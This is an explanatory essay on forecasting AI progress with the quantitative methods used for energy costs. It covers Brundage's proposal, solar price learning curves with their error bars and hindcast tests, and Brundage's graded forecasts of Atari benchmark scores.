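# Forecasting AI progress the way energy technologies are forecast: simple quantitative models and their record

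## The proposal to model AI progress as other technologies are modelled

Technological forecasting means estimating how the cost or performance of a technology will change. For a few technologies, the record is long and regular enough that forecasters can also estimate how wrong they are likely to be. Solar power is the standard example. Its price has a natural unit, dollars per watt of capacity in full sunlight, and the data start in the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a price of $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, with an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980. They calculated the errors a simple extrapolation would have produced in the past for 53 technologies, and used those errors to judge how reliable it would be for solar modules. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would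 be at or above its 2013 level.

That modest statement gives a quantity, a date and a probability, so anyone can check it when the date comes. Farmer and Lafond needed no theory of why solar cells get cheaper, and they did not assume that everything does. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated within a factor of about three with no overall trend, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive after the first plants opened. Experts did not expect the rise in nuclear costs, and for several decades their forecasts were too low by a factor of about three.

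Miles Brundage, a researcher who had come to AI from energy policy, proposed in 2015 that people at least try to make statements of this kind about artificial intelligence. Knowing what can be counted in AI makes his proposal easier to understand.

### Inputs, outputs and doubling times

Most of the things that can be counted are inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer stores them, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. To train a model, developers run a program over a very large stock of examples while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer or act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI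 Safety Report 2026*, estimate that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. They name data and algorithms as two other inputs that drive progress, and call one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute.

These inputs have grown by roughly constant factors, so it is convenient to describe them by their doubling times. A quantity that multiplies by g every year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It has therefore doubled every 5.2 months, or grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Solar prices, falling 10% a year, take about six and a half years to halve.

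These rates measure different things. The chip figure is a price, like dollars per watt for solar panels. The 5× training figure largely reflects developers spending more, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. It is closer to the number of solar panels installed than to the price of a panel.

The larger difficulty is with outputs. Buyers of solar panels more or less want watts, but people who use AI systems want them to perform tasks, and FLOP are only an input to that. Researchers mainly measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may have seen the questions during training, which inflates its score, and Bengio and colleagues add that laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Abilities can also improve abruptly. Language models became much better at adding large numbers once people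 prompted them to work step by step, where one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew. Bengio and colleagues' assessment, which drew on more than 100 experts, reports that inputs have grown exponentially for years, but concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. A forecasting model would have to relate these smoothly growing inputs to outputs that improve unevenly.

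### Static benchmarks and a single survey question

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) set out what a model of AI progress might need. Brundage was then at Arizona State University and had earlier worked on energy policy in Washington. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that he moved to AI because it seemed more neglected. His citations reflect his energy background. They include *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which tested forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, and *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies* (Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur, 2013), which tried to explain the rate at which people file energy patents.

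He started from the premise that people arguing about AI already had models of its progress but mostly left them implicit. Someone who expects machines to take over office work in twenty years is assuming something about how fast machines improve and at which tasks. So is someone who expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Neither usually states the assumption precisely enough for others to test it or make forecasts from it.

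Brundage found two bodies of existing research that came close to what he needed. The first was the literature on evaluating AI, which had plenty of benchmarks, but he objected that they were static. A benchmark measures how well one system, or the field, performs on one task at one moment. It has no variable for time or effort, so it can't be used to extrapolate. The people who built benchmarks were also mostly trying to spur progress on a particular problem, and had little reason to ask how a gain on one test relates to a gain on another. Brundage wanted a hierarchy, with specific tasks at the bottom, broader abilities such as vision or language in the middle and general intelligence at the top, and some account of what drives progress at each level.

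The second was the literature on predicting AI. By 2015 there had been at least nine surveys of opinion about AI's future, which typically asked when "human-level AI" would arrive. The answers ranged widely, and some respondents rejected the question. AI already far exceeded people at some tasks and was hopeless at others, so there might never be a particular day on which it reached human level. Even if there were, the date would be of little use for many purposes. To take an invented example, a machine that does a third of a clerk's tasks very cheaply could matter a great deal to clerks while being nowhere near human level. Technological unemployment is the worry that Brundage returns to most. A forecast of which tasks will become easy to automate, and in what order, would help policymakers even without dates.

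When Wiblin asked him two years later whether he was trying to predict what would happen and when, he answered that he wanted at least to understand what was plausible. Predicting dates was not his main aim, and a model can be useful without doing so if it makes people write down their assumptions.

Part of Brundage's case for modelling AI progress is that it would help with prediction, and he supported this with the record of forecasting in general. Short-range technology forecasts do better than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts do better than qualitative ones. Predictions about AI that rest on a model have generally done better than those that rest on intuition. Finally, he cited Nagy and colleagues' finding that costs across many technologies follow a simple exponential surprisingly well. This last piece of evidence is the strongest of the four and also the furthest from AI.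 It concerns the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of something, such as a transistor or a barrel of beer. Nagy and colleagues chose that measure knowing that it ignores a good deal, such as a computer's speed, storage capacity and size. Brundage conceded that finding the right metric for AI, and the right variables to drive it, would not always be easy.

### What the model would have to contain

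Computing hardware comes first on Brundage's list. He wanted the model to include it as an explicit variable with its own uncertainty, because he saw four ways it interacts with software.

The most familiar link is that a given algorithm performs better on faster machines. Faster chips allow neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI, to have more adjustable numbers and learn from more data in a reasonable time. Software can also make more hardware usable. A program that runs on one machine can't use many until someone finds a way to split the work, as DistBelief and Gorila, two systems of the period that Brundage cites, did for neural networks. Better chips or a better algorithm can also deliver the same result sooner. Finally, faster machines let researchers try more ideas in a month, and a wider range of them, so hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms too.

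This last link makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Brundage cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who looked at several areas of computing and found that better algorithms had contributed about 50–100% as much improvement as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. But if some of those algorithms exist only because researchers had the machines to test them on, this split understates hardware's contribution. It also means that a forecaster cannot extrapolate the two trends separately and multiply them, at least not if hardware growth is about to change, because a slowdown in chips would later slow progress in algorithms too.

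In Brundage's model, a result that took weeks of expert adjustment by hand represents less progress than the same result without it. His example is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari video games. Nobody had to retune its settings for each game or point out which objects on the screen mattered, and this impressed people as much as its scores did. By the same reasoning, it is progress when a non-expert can get a result that used to take a graduate student. Brundage added the qualification "other things being equal", since a person and a machine together may do better than either alone, and that is also progress.

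AI progress also depends on the people doing the research, so the model needs some measure of their effort. Brundage mentions two: research years weighted by quality, and funding, which he says work on clean energy had used. Bettencourt and colleagues gathered about 73,000 energy patents from 1970 to 2009 and found that patenting rose steeply in the last decade while research funding stayed low. To explain this, they fitted P ∝ R^α C^β, where P is cumulative patents, R is cumulative public research spending and C is cumulative production. For solar power the best fit had α = 0.22 and β = 0.41, so 1% more cumulative production went with about 0.4% more patents, and 1% more cumulative public research spending with about 0.2% more. Public research spending alone gave a curve of the wrong shape and missed the recent rise. At least in solar, growing markets were drawing in private effort that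 did not appear in any research budget. Measuring effort in AI by public grants would probably miss private effort on a larger scale.

More training data can improve performance much as more hardware does, but some jobs leave huge written records and others leave almost none. Tasks that look equally hard may therefore be automated at quite different times.

Brundage also worried that modelling abilities separately would miss the difficulty of combining them. In 2015 researchers built some systems that were good at language and others that were good at vision, but he noted that this did not mean anyone could automate a customer service job that needs both at once. Because employers bundle tasks into jobs, a model of individual abilities would be little help in predicting which jobs could be automated unless it included how easily abilities can be combined. He suggested borrowing from a theory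 of human intelligence in which abilities strengthen one another as they develop. In a model of AI, the interaction terms could be positive, where two abilities help each other, or negative, where combining them weakens both.

Events have probably changed this part of the list the most. A single general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 now handles text, images and audio, and developers achieved this mostly by training large models on broad data, without solving integration as a separate problem. Performance is still uneven, though, and Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged", able to excel on difficult benchmarks while failing at some basic tasks.

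Brundage's less obvious proposal, to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, has held up better. He thought it misleading to speak of the state of the art in, say, machine vision, because the same algorithm performs differently on an ordinary home computer and on the world's largest cluster, and which result matters depends on the question. He proposed stating the resources behind each state of the art: the hardware, the data and the amount of human help. This is now hard to avoid, though it may have looked like tidiness when he wrote it. "Reasoning" models do better the more compute they use while answering, so one model can have a range of scores on the same test, and a score is hard to interpret without its compute budget.

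The remaining entry concerns buyers, since an economist asking which jobs machines will do has to consider what customers will accept and at what price, as well as what engineers can build. A system that beats people nearly every time but then fails disastrously, in a way no person would, may be worthless to a company that fears lawsuits. Average scores don't reveal such failures, so Brundage wanted measures of worst-case performance. Brundage also wanted measures that show degrees of progress, because a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from a pass-or-fail test like the Turing test.

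The paper lists what could go into a model but gives no quantities or method. It contains no equations, no curves fitted to data, and no forecast. Brundage acknowledged this about the hardware links, which he offered as building blocks whose structure and parameters others would have to establish from evidence.

The list is also in some tension with the research that inspired it. Nagy and colleagues got good results from rules with a single explanatory variable, either time (the generalised form of Moore's law) or cumulative production (Wright's law). A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted badly, and they dropped it. Brundage's model would have half a dozen variables or more, several of which nobody had measured. Extra variables can still help. Bettencourt and colleagues needed market growth as well as public research spending to account for patenting, and Farmer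 and Lafond thought data on production, patents or research would probably improve on their own simple rule. But a forecaster who uses such a variable needs measurements of it and must then forecast it too. Until those measurements exist for AI, the list is perhaps most useful as a set of questions to ask about a simple projection, such as whether the hardware behind an extrapolated score grew at a steady rate, whether people did less or more of the tuning, and whether anyone would pay for the result.

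### Counting the costs behind a score

Three years later, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea of stating resources along with results more fully. Brundage helped write it with colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere. He had by then moved to the institute, where he worked on methods for analysing AI development scenarios, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

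They list eight resources that an AI system may consume: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (labelling, teaching and the like), computation, network facilities and time. Write ψ for performance and r for the amounts of these resources. For any one user with consistent preferences there is then a utility function U(ψ, r), which rises with performance and falls with cost. In the simplest case it separates into a benefit minus a sum of costs:

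U = B(ψ) − Σₓ Cₓ(rₓ)

A firm could express every term in dollars and get something close to the single number that solar forecasters use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also separate the cost of creating a system, C, from the cost Cʲ of applying it for user j. With n users, the total is C + ΣCʲ. As n grows, the average cost per user approaches the average cost of application, because the cost of creation is divided among more users. It can therefore be worth spending heavily to make a system general. Later speech recognisers, for example, did not need the hours of adjustment for each new speaker that early ones did.

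Users differ, however, and a large company will pay for compute that a student cannot afford. When no single utility function suits everyone, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the Pareto front instead. A system is on the front if no other system matches it on every dimension and beats it on at least one. Progress then means pushing the front outward in a region that matters to some users, so achieving last year's score on a task with a tenth of the compute counts as progress.

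They tried this on DeepMind's programs for the board game Go, comparing playing strength, compute and reliance on human play. AlphaGo Fan, the version that played the professional Fan Hui, fell behind the front because the later AlphaGo Zero played better with less compute and without learning from human games. AlphaZero was not on the front either, although many people regarded it as a breakthrough. Its most interesting feature was that it could learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but none of the three axes measured generality.

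More important for forecasting, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues often could not find out what resources the AI systems had used. None of the publications on the five Go systems they examined covered hardware as a resource. Among 20 systems for playing Atari games, they found a full account of computation for only three, and they had to estimate much of the rest from the type of method or from remarks in later papers. Nearly all the performance scores were available. Solar researchers can fit a cost curve because somebody recorded what the modules cost, but AI researchers in those years mostly recorded performance.

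### Few attempts by 2020

Five years after Brundage's proposal, few people had taken it up. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) called modelling AI progress an ambitious goal that had seen few efforts. It credited Brundage with discussing the possibility and otherwise cited a few simple extrapolations, such as those of the compute used for notable systems.

They also used a Delphi study to ask specialists what the field should do next. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then respond again. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part and 12 rated the resulting questions from 1 to 5. "How can we model AI progress?" scored 3.76 for importance, just under the average of 3.83, and the more detailed questions about modelling scored lower still. The gap of 0.07 is well within the noise, since only nine people rated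 that question and their answers varied a good deal. A clearer result is that the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest of all, at 4.62. Among methods, plain extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, though from just six raters. These experts seem to have been fairly content with simple projections and much more concerned with finding out whether they work.

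Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that Nagy and colleagues had shown extrapolation to be effective for technology, but that there was "no evidence that this applies to AI". This is a little too strong, because they themselves describe a case where it worked. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One success in one game does not validate a method, since nobody keeps a record of the extrapolations that people made and then forgot. But unlike most of AI, chess had a rating scale that stayed in use for decades and that everyone accepted as a measure of playing strength.

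Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the main difficulty was finding an indicator that has enough data and bears on something decision makers care about. Extending a trend is much easier. The price of a watt of solar capacity has met both conditions for long enough that forecasters can test rules for extending it against past prices.

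## Solar power: how a cost curve is fitted, extended and tested

The two rules that did well in Nagy and colleagues' tests can each be written in one line. The generalised form of Moore's law relates the price y to time t:

y = B e^(−μt)

Wright's law relates it to cumulative production x, the total amount of the product that anyone has made so far:

y = B x^(−w)

The constant B sets the level of the price, while μ and w set how fast it falls. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, published his rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, wrote about the number of transistors on a chip, and others later applied the same exponential form to prices. Under Moore's law the price falls over time however much manufacturers build, while under Wright's law it falls only as total production to date grows.

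People usually quote Wright's exponent, w, as a learning rate, the percentage fall in price for each doubling of cumulative production. Each doubling multiplies the price by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20%.

These sound like rival theories of progress, but in practice it is hard to tell them apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

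y = B A^(−w) e^(−wgt)

which is just Moore's law with μ = wg. If w = 0.32 and g = 0.30, the exponent is 0.096 and the price falls by about 9% a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this on 41 years of solar prices. They estimated w at 0.380 and g at 0.318, which multiply to 0.1209. The trend they measured directly against time was 0.1213.

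The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If g dropped from 0.30 to 0.10 in the example above, Wright's law would imply that costs fall about 3% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 9%.

### Measuring the slope

You can roughly estimate solar's learning rate from the price and cumulative capacity at two dates. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a module price of $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. Over the same period cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to 578,553, which is almost 21 doublings. The price fell by a factor of 281, so on average each doubling divided it by the 20.9th root of 281, or 1.31, which is a learning rate of 24%. The article gives 19.3% because it takes the 0.31 from 1.31 as Wright's exponent, which is really 0.39. Lafond and colleagues' exponent of 0.38 gives 23%, and they cite a review of earlier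 solar studies that found an average of 20.2%. The gap between 20% and 24% compounds, so after ten more doublings the price would be 11% of today's at the lower rate and 6% at the higher.

A learning rate also means little without the growth rate of production. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the learning rate is 83% for milk and 5% for Danish wind turbines, yet the cost of wind turbines fell almost twice as fast each year. Milk production grows so slowly that cumulative production takes about a century to double. The milk figure also depends partly on an estimate of past production. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues inferred earlier production from the growth rate, and this correction is largest for products whose production grows slowly.

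Forecasters also have to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Companies build several variants of them in many countries, and a manufacturer might learn from every electrolyser in the world or mainly from the kind it makes. The study found that different defensible assumptions about this lead to materially different cost projections, even at the same learning rate. The choice is simpler for solar modules, which forecasters generally treat as one product with one world total.

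Forecasters must also choose a starting point. Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line through the logarithms of past prices and extended it to make their forecasts. Solar electricity prices had recently risen above the trend when their data ended in 2009, so their forecast began with a sharp drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the latest price and subtracted the average yearly fall. They assumed that prices follow a random walk with drift, in which a shock such as a silicon shortage permanently shifts the path of future prices. Their method gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Only the first and last prices affect its estimated slope, because the prices in between cancel out when the yearly changes are averaged.

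### Deriving the error bars

The random walk makes it possible to work out how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Suppose that each year the logarithm of the price changes by −μ plus a random shock n, which has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the shocks in other years. A forecaster has m yearly changes to work with, and estimates μ by their average, μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log price minus μ̂τ. What actually happens is the latest log price minus μτ, plus the next τ shocks. The error is the difference:

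τ(μ̂ − μ) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ)

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τσ². An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², so the mistake in the slope contributes τ²σ²/m. Past shocks caused the mistake in the slope and are independent of future ones, so the two contributions also add:

forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

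Uncertainty about the slope accounts for τ/(τ + m) of this variance. The share is half when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back (τ = m), and it grows as the forecast extends further. With only five yearly changes, it is four fifths for a 20-year forecast.

Many published projections are in this position. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its central scenario assumes that payloads keep growing at their average rate from 2010 to 2025, which was 13.3% a year. If that growth behaves like a random walk with drift, and 15 years of it are used to forecast the next 15, half the variance of the forecast error comes from uncertainty in the estimated growth rate. The study chose 2010 because a statistical test suggested that the cost curve had steepened around then, so it is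 also somewhat uncertain which years belong to the trend.

### Forecasts of prices already known

The formula's assumptions might be wrong, so forecasters test it with a hindcast. They pick a past date, fit the formula to data from before it, and compare the resulting forecasts with what followed. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit any history, but that flexibility doesn't help it predict prices that weren't used in the fitting.

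Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts from every feasible date in their 62 records, which were between 10 and 39 years long, and got 37,745 errors for the five rules they kept. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. A rule based only on annual production, which would be right if economies of scale explained everything, did clearly worse over short periods, but not by much. On their estimates, a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 whichever rule they used. Errors differed roughly ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

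Farmer and Lafond tested whether they could also predict the size of the errors. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of prices and looking up to 20 years ahead. To compare errors across technologies as different as transistors and beer, they divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility.

The errors grew with τ much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. They added a parameter for it, θ, which is zero when shocks are independent. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well, but the values they estimated for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors they were trying to explain, so the overall width of their error bars is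 not an independent prediction. It is more impressive that a single value of θ, used for all 53 technologies, matched the errors at nearly every horizon up to 20 years and gave roughly the right proportion of large and small ones.

They also tested forecasts based on more history, up to 16 yearly changes. The errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology had a stable trend. If trends had shifted often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

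Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 of those 53 products. They used actual production over the forecast period, which gave Wright's law a considerable advantage because no forecaster could have known those figures. Even so, it only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

This happens because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out yearly variation. Lafond and colleagues showed that if annual production grows at rate g with some random variation, the variance of the total's growth is about tanh(g/2) times that of annual production's growth, or 0.15 times at g = 0.30. Annual production can grow very unevenly while the total stays close to an exponential, which makes the effect of production hard to distinguish from that of time. Separating them would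 be easier if production had grown erratically, but in these data it mostly did not.

### The solar forecast and the price in 2019

These pieces are enough to reproduce Farmer and Lafond's estimate of a 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030. Their data had 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, with an average fall of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Seventeen years at that average rate brings the price down from $0.82 to a median of $0.15 a watt. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.0225 × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, and so a standard deviation of 0.76. To be no lower in 2030, the price would have to end at least 2.2 standard deviations above the median, which has a probability of about 1%. Setting θ to 0.63 raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and the probability to 5%.

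The resulting 95% range for 2030 is about 2 cents to about $1.10. It is wide mostly because solar prices have been volatile. They stopped falling for several years in the early 2000s, which counts towards the estimated variance.

For 2019, the same method gives a median price of $0.45 and a one-standard-deviation range of $0.27 to $0.76. Our World in Data's price for that year, $0.38, falls within the range, though the two sources may not use the same year's dollars. This interim test is weak, because a price almost twice as high would also have fallen within the range.

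### Technologies missing from the tests

All of this evidence comes from products that mostly got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They say they were interested in technologies that improve, but they applied the filter to each complete record, including the years used to test the hindcasts. If a product got cheaper for six years and then more expensive for fifteen, a forecaster in year six would have extended the fall and been badly wrong. The filter tends to remove such products.

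The original 66 were not a random sample either. Researchers assembled them largely from published studies of cost curves, and people are more likely to publish a cost curve when costs have fallen. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Farmer and Lafond found that their results barely changed when they discarded half the technologies at random, but random removal can't correct a bias that the whole collection shares. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample bias is probably strong.

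Our World in Data goes further and says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, giving bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. It offers no count, which would be hard to produce without a list of all products.

 

For solar, the objection is weaker than it first seems. The price had been falling for decades by 2013, so technologies with long records of improvement are a reasonable comparison group. But the error bars should also cover the chance that such a record ends, and the tests probably understate how often that happens.

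### Whether production causes the fall

An appealing explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. But falling prices also attract buyers, which increases production, and either effect produces the same curve. The direction of causation hardly matters for forecasting business as usual, but it matters a great deal to a government considering subsidies to make solar panels cheaper.

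Data from the Second World War help separate the two, because the US military bought weapons to meet the needs of the war, largely regardless of price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer collected data on this production for *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). Production also rose and then fell, according to a summary from Lafond and Farmer's institute, INET Oxford. Because production didn't move in step with either cumulative production or time, they could estimate the effects separately. They found that growing experience and a trend unrelated to production each accounted for roughly half the fall in costs.

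This research attributes only about half of the fall in prices to experience, although Our World in Data cites it as showing that experience drove prices down. If the same split applied to solar, which the wartime data cannot establish, slowing production growth from 0.30 to 0.10 in the earlier example would reduce the annual fall in price from 9% to about 6%. Under Wright's law alone, it would drop to 3%.

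Research on solar also suggests a mixture. Our World in Data summarises work by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, who attribute the fall in module prices to causes including larger factories, more efficient panels, cheaper silicon, competition that kept profits low, and research and development. Larger factories plainly depend on a larger market. Research spending may not, although Lafond and colleagues mention an argument that companies invest in research because they expect to sell more. If so, production would lower prices by encouraging research.

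### Experts and official models

Most energy decisions have relied on expert judgement or large economic models, so simple rules need to forecast better than those do. For six energy technologies, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took the ranges experts had given in past surveys, generated forecasts from the same period with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both with costs in 2019. The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The rules' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC.

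Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and market changes across the energy sector made costs fall faster. If so, the six technologies are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Meng and colleagues also caution against concluding that simple rules beat experts in general. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which covered a wider range of products, had tended to put costs slightly too low at long horizons.

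The experts' main mistake was to give ranges that were too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews of other technology forecasts have found the same overconfidence. Social pressure may also contribute to the experts' pessimism. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much.

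Experts seem to do better when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate a design's complexity and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. In a test on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method is most useful for technologies too new to have their own cost curve.

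The official models did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the models used to plan energy policy had underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. On average, these models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year in the 2010s, but they actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. Extending the long-run trend of 10% a year would have given 65%, still too little but much closer. Some modellers had also assumed minimum costs, and actual costs fell below them. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar and batteries remain too pessimistic.

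Way and colleagues used simple probabilistic forecasts to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They concluded that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, even before counting any benefit to the climate. They supported the method with hindcasts on more than 50 technologies. The hindcasts show that costs fall as production grows, but the comparison between a fast and a slow transition is valid only if the growth in production causes some of that fall.

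### How long the curve can continue

Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, which has proved harder to predict than cost. Farmer and Lafond included a rough extrapolation in which solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but warned that production strays from exponential growth more than costs do. Even a fifth of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy use, would be about 5.5 petawatt-hours a year. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, puts the yearly addition of renewable generation at about 0.4 petawatt-hours. Farmer and Lafond's price forecast has held up so far, but their production forecast is about to fail by a wide margin.

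Solar has grown by roughly 30% a year over the past three decades and is still growing quickly. Some researchers have fitted S-shaped curves to estimate when growth will level off. Baumgärtner re-examined this work and found that many of the results were not robust, because the curves were too flexible for the available data. Solar and wind deployment had not yet departed significantly from exponential growth, and there was no reliable sign of when they would.

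Costs may stop falling before deployment stops growing. The materials in a module set a minimum for its cost, and solar electricity also requires spending on land, installation and finance. Baumgärtner therefore forecast each cost component separately. On these forecasts, solar electricity will probably keep getting cheaper, while onshore wind may soon be close to its minimum cost.

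## Atari game scores: a simple projection and its result

When Brundage made his first numerical projections of AI progress in the spring of 2016, he had a few years of scores from Atari video games, whereas solar forecasters have decades of prices.

The scores came from a benchmark of up to 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The programs that play them use reinforcement learning: they start out pressing buttons more or less at random and gradually learn which actions lead to more points. Because points mean different things in different games, researchers put every game on a common scale:

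normalised score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human tester − random play)

If random play earns 100 points, a professional tester 1,100 and the program 1,600, the program's normalised score is 150%. Researchers train a separate copy of the program on each game, normally with the same settings, and report the median or mean score across games.

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) warn in *Rainbow* that a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean because programs score orders of magnitude higher than people in them. The median avoids this problem but doesn't reflect performance on the hardest games. With 57 games, a program could score zero on 28 and still have an excellent median.

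The starting position also affects the score. Under "no-op starts", the program does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, and then plays. Under "human starts", it takes over at a random point in a game that a human expert began, which is harder. Rainbow has a median score of 223% with no-op starts and 153% with human starts.

### Two lines on a graph

Scores were rising quickly at the time. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reported that a single change to an existing program had raised its median score from 111% to 128%. In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best medians so far, fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to them, and posted the graph on Twitter, noting that a serious version would include error bars. In May he forecast that, if progress was fairly predictable, the best median under no-op starts would be around 190–250% by the end of the year, with the range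 given by the gap between the line and the curve.

Two DeepMind papers that November seemed to confirm Brundage's forecast. In a January 2017 blog post, he wrote that their median scores were roughly at the bottom and top of his range. He concluded that there "may be high marginal returns" to quantifying AI progress and extrapolating it over short periods, and suggested that forecasters use Farmer and Lafond's error bars.

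The 2016 result is less impressive on a closer look. The lower score was apparently the 145.6% in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), well short of 190%. The higher was the 250% that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues reported for a program called UNREAL in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). They had tried 50 settings on each game, whereas most researchers used one group of settings for all games. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) also lists UNREAL's 250% as its score under human starts, and gives 331% under no-op starts, the condition Brundage had named. So one result was below his range and the other, under the condition he named, was above it. He was roughly right about the size of the improvement, but whether the forecast came true depends on rules he hadn't written down.

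This also affected the next forecast, because Brundage thought only the highest reported score should count, and the 250% made an exponential trend look more likely. A year later he said that his 2017 forecast had been about programs that use the same settings for every game, for which he put the 2016 record at about 150%, so he had extended the trend in one kind of score to predict another.

### The forecasts for 2017

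In his January 2017 post, Brundage gave an 80% probability that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year, and 60% that it would be between 400% and 500%. He gave a 60% probability that the mean, then at 877%, would be between 1,500% and 4,000%. He chose these ranges by extending the trends on a graph and judging by eye. He did not calculate the error bars that he recommended to others.

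He made other forecasts too, mostly without a trend to extend, and graded them all a year later. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

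| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
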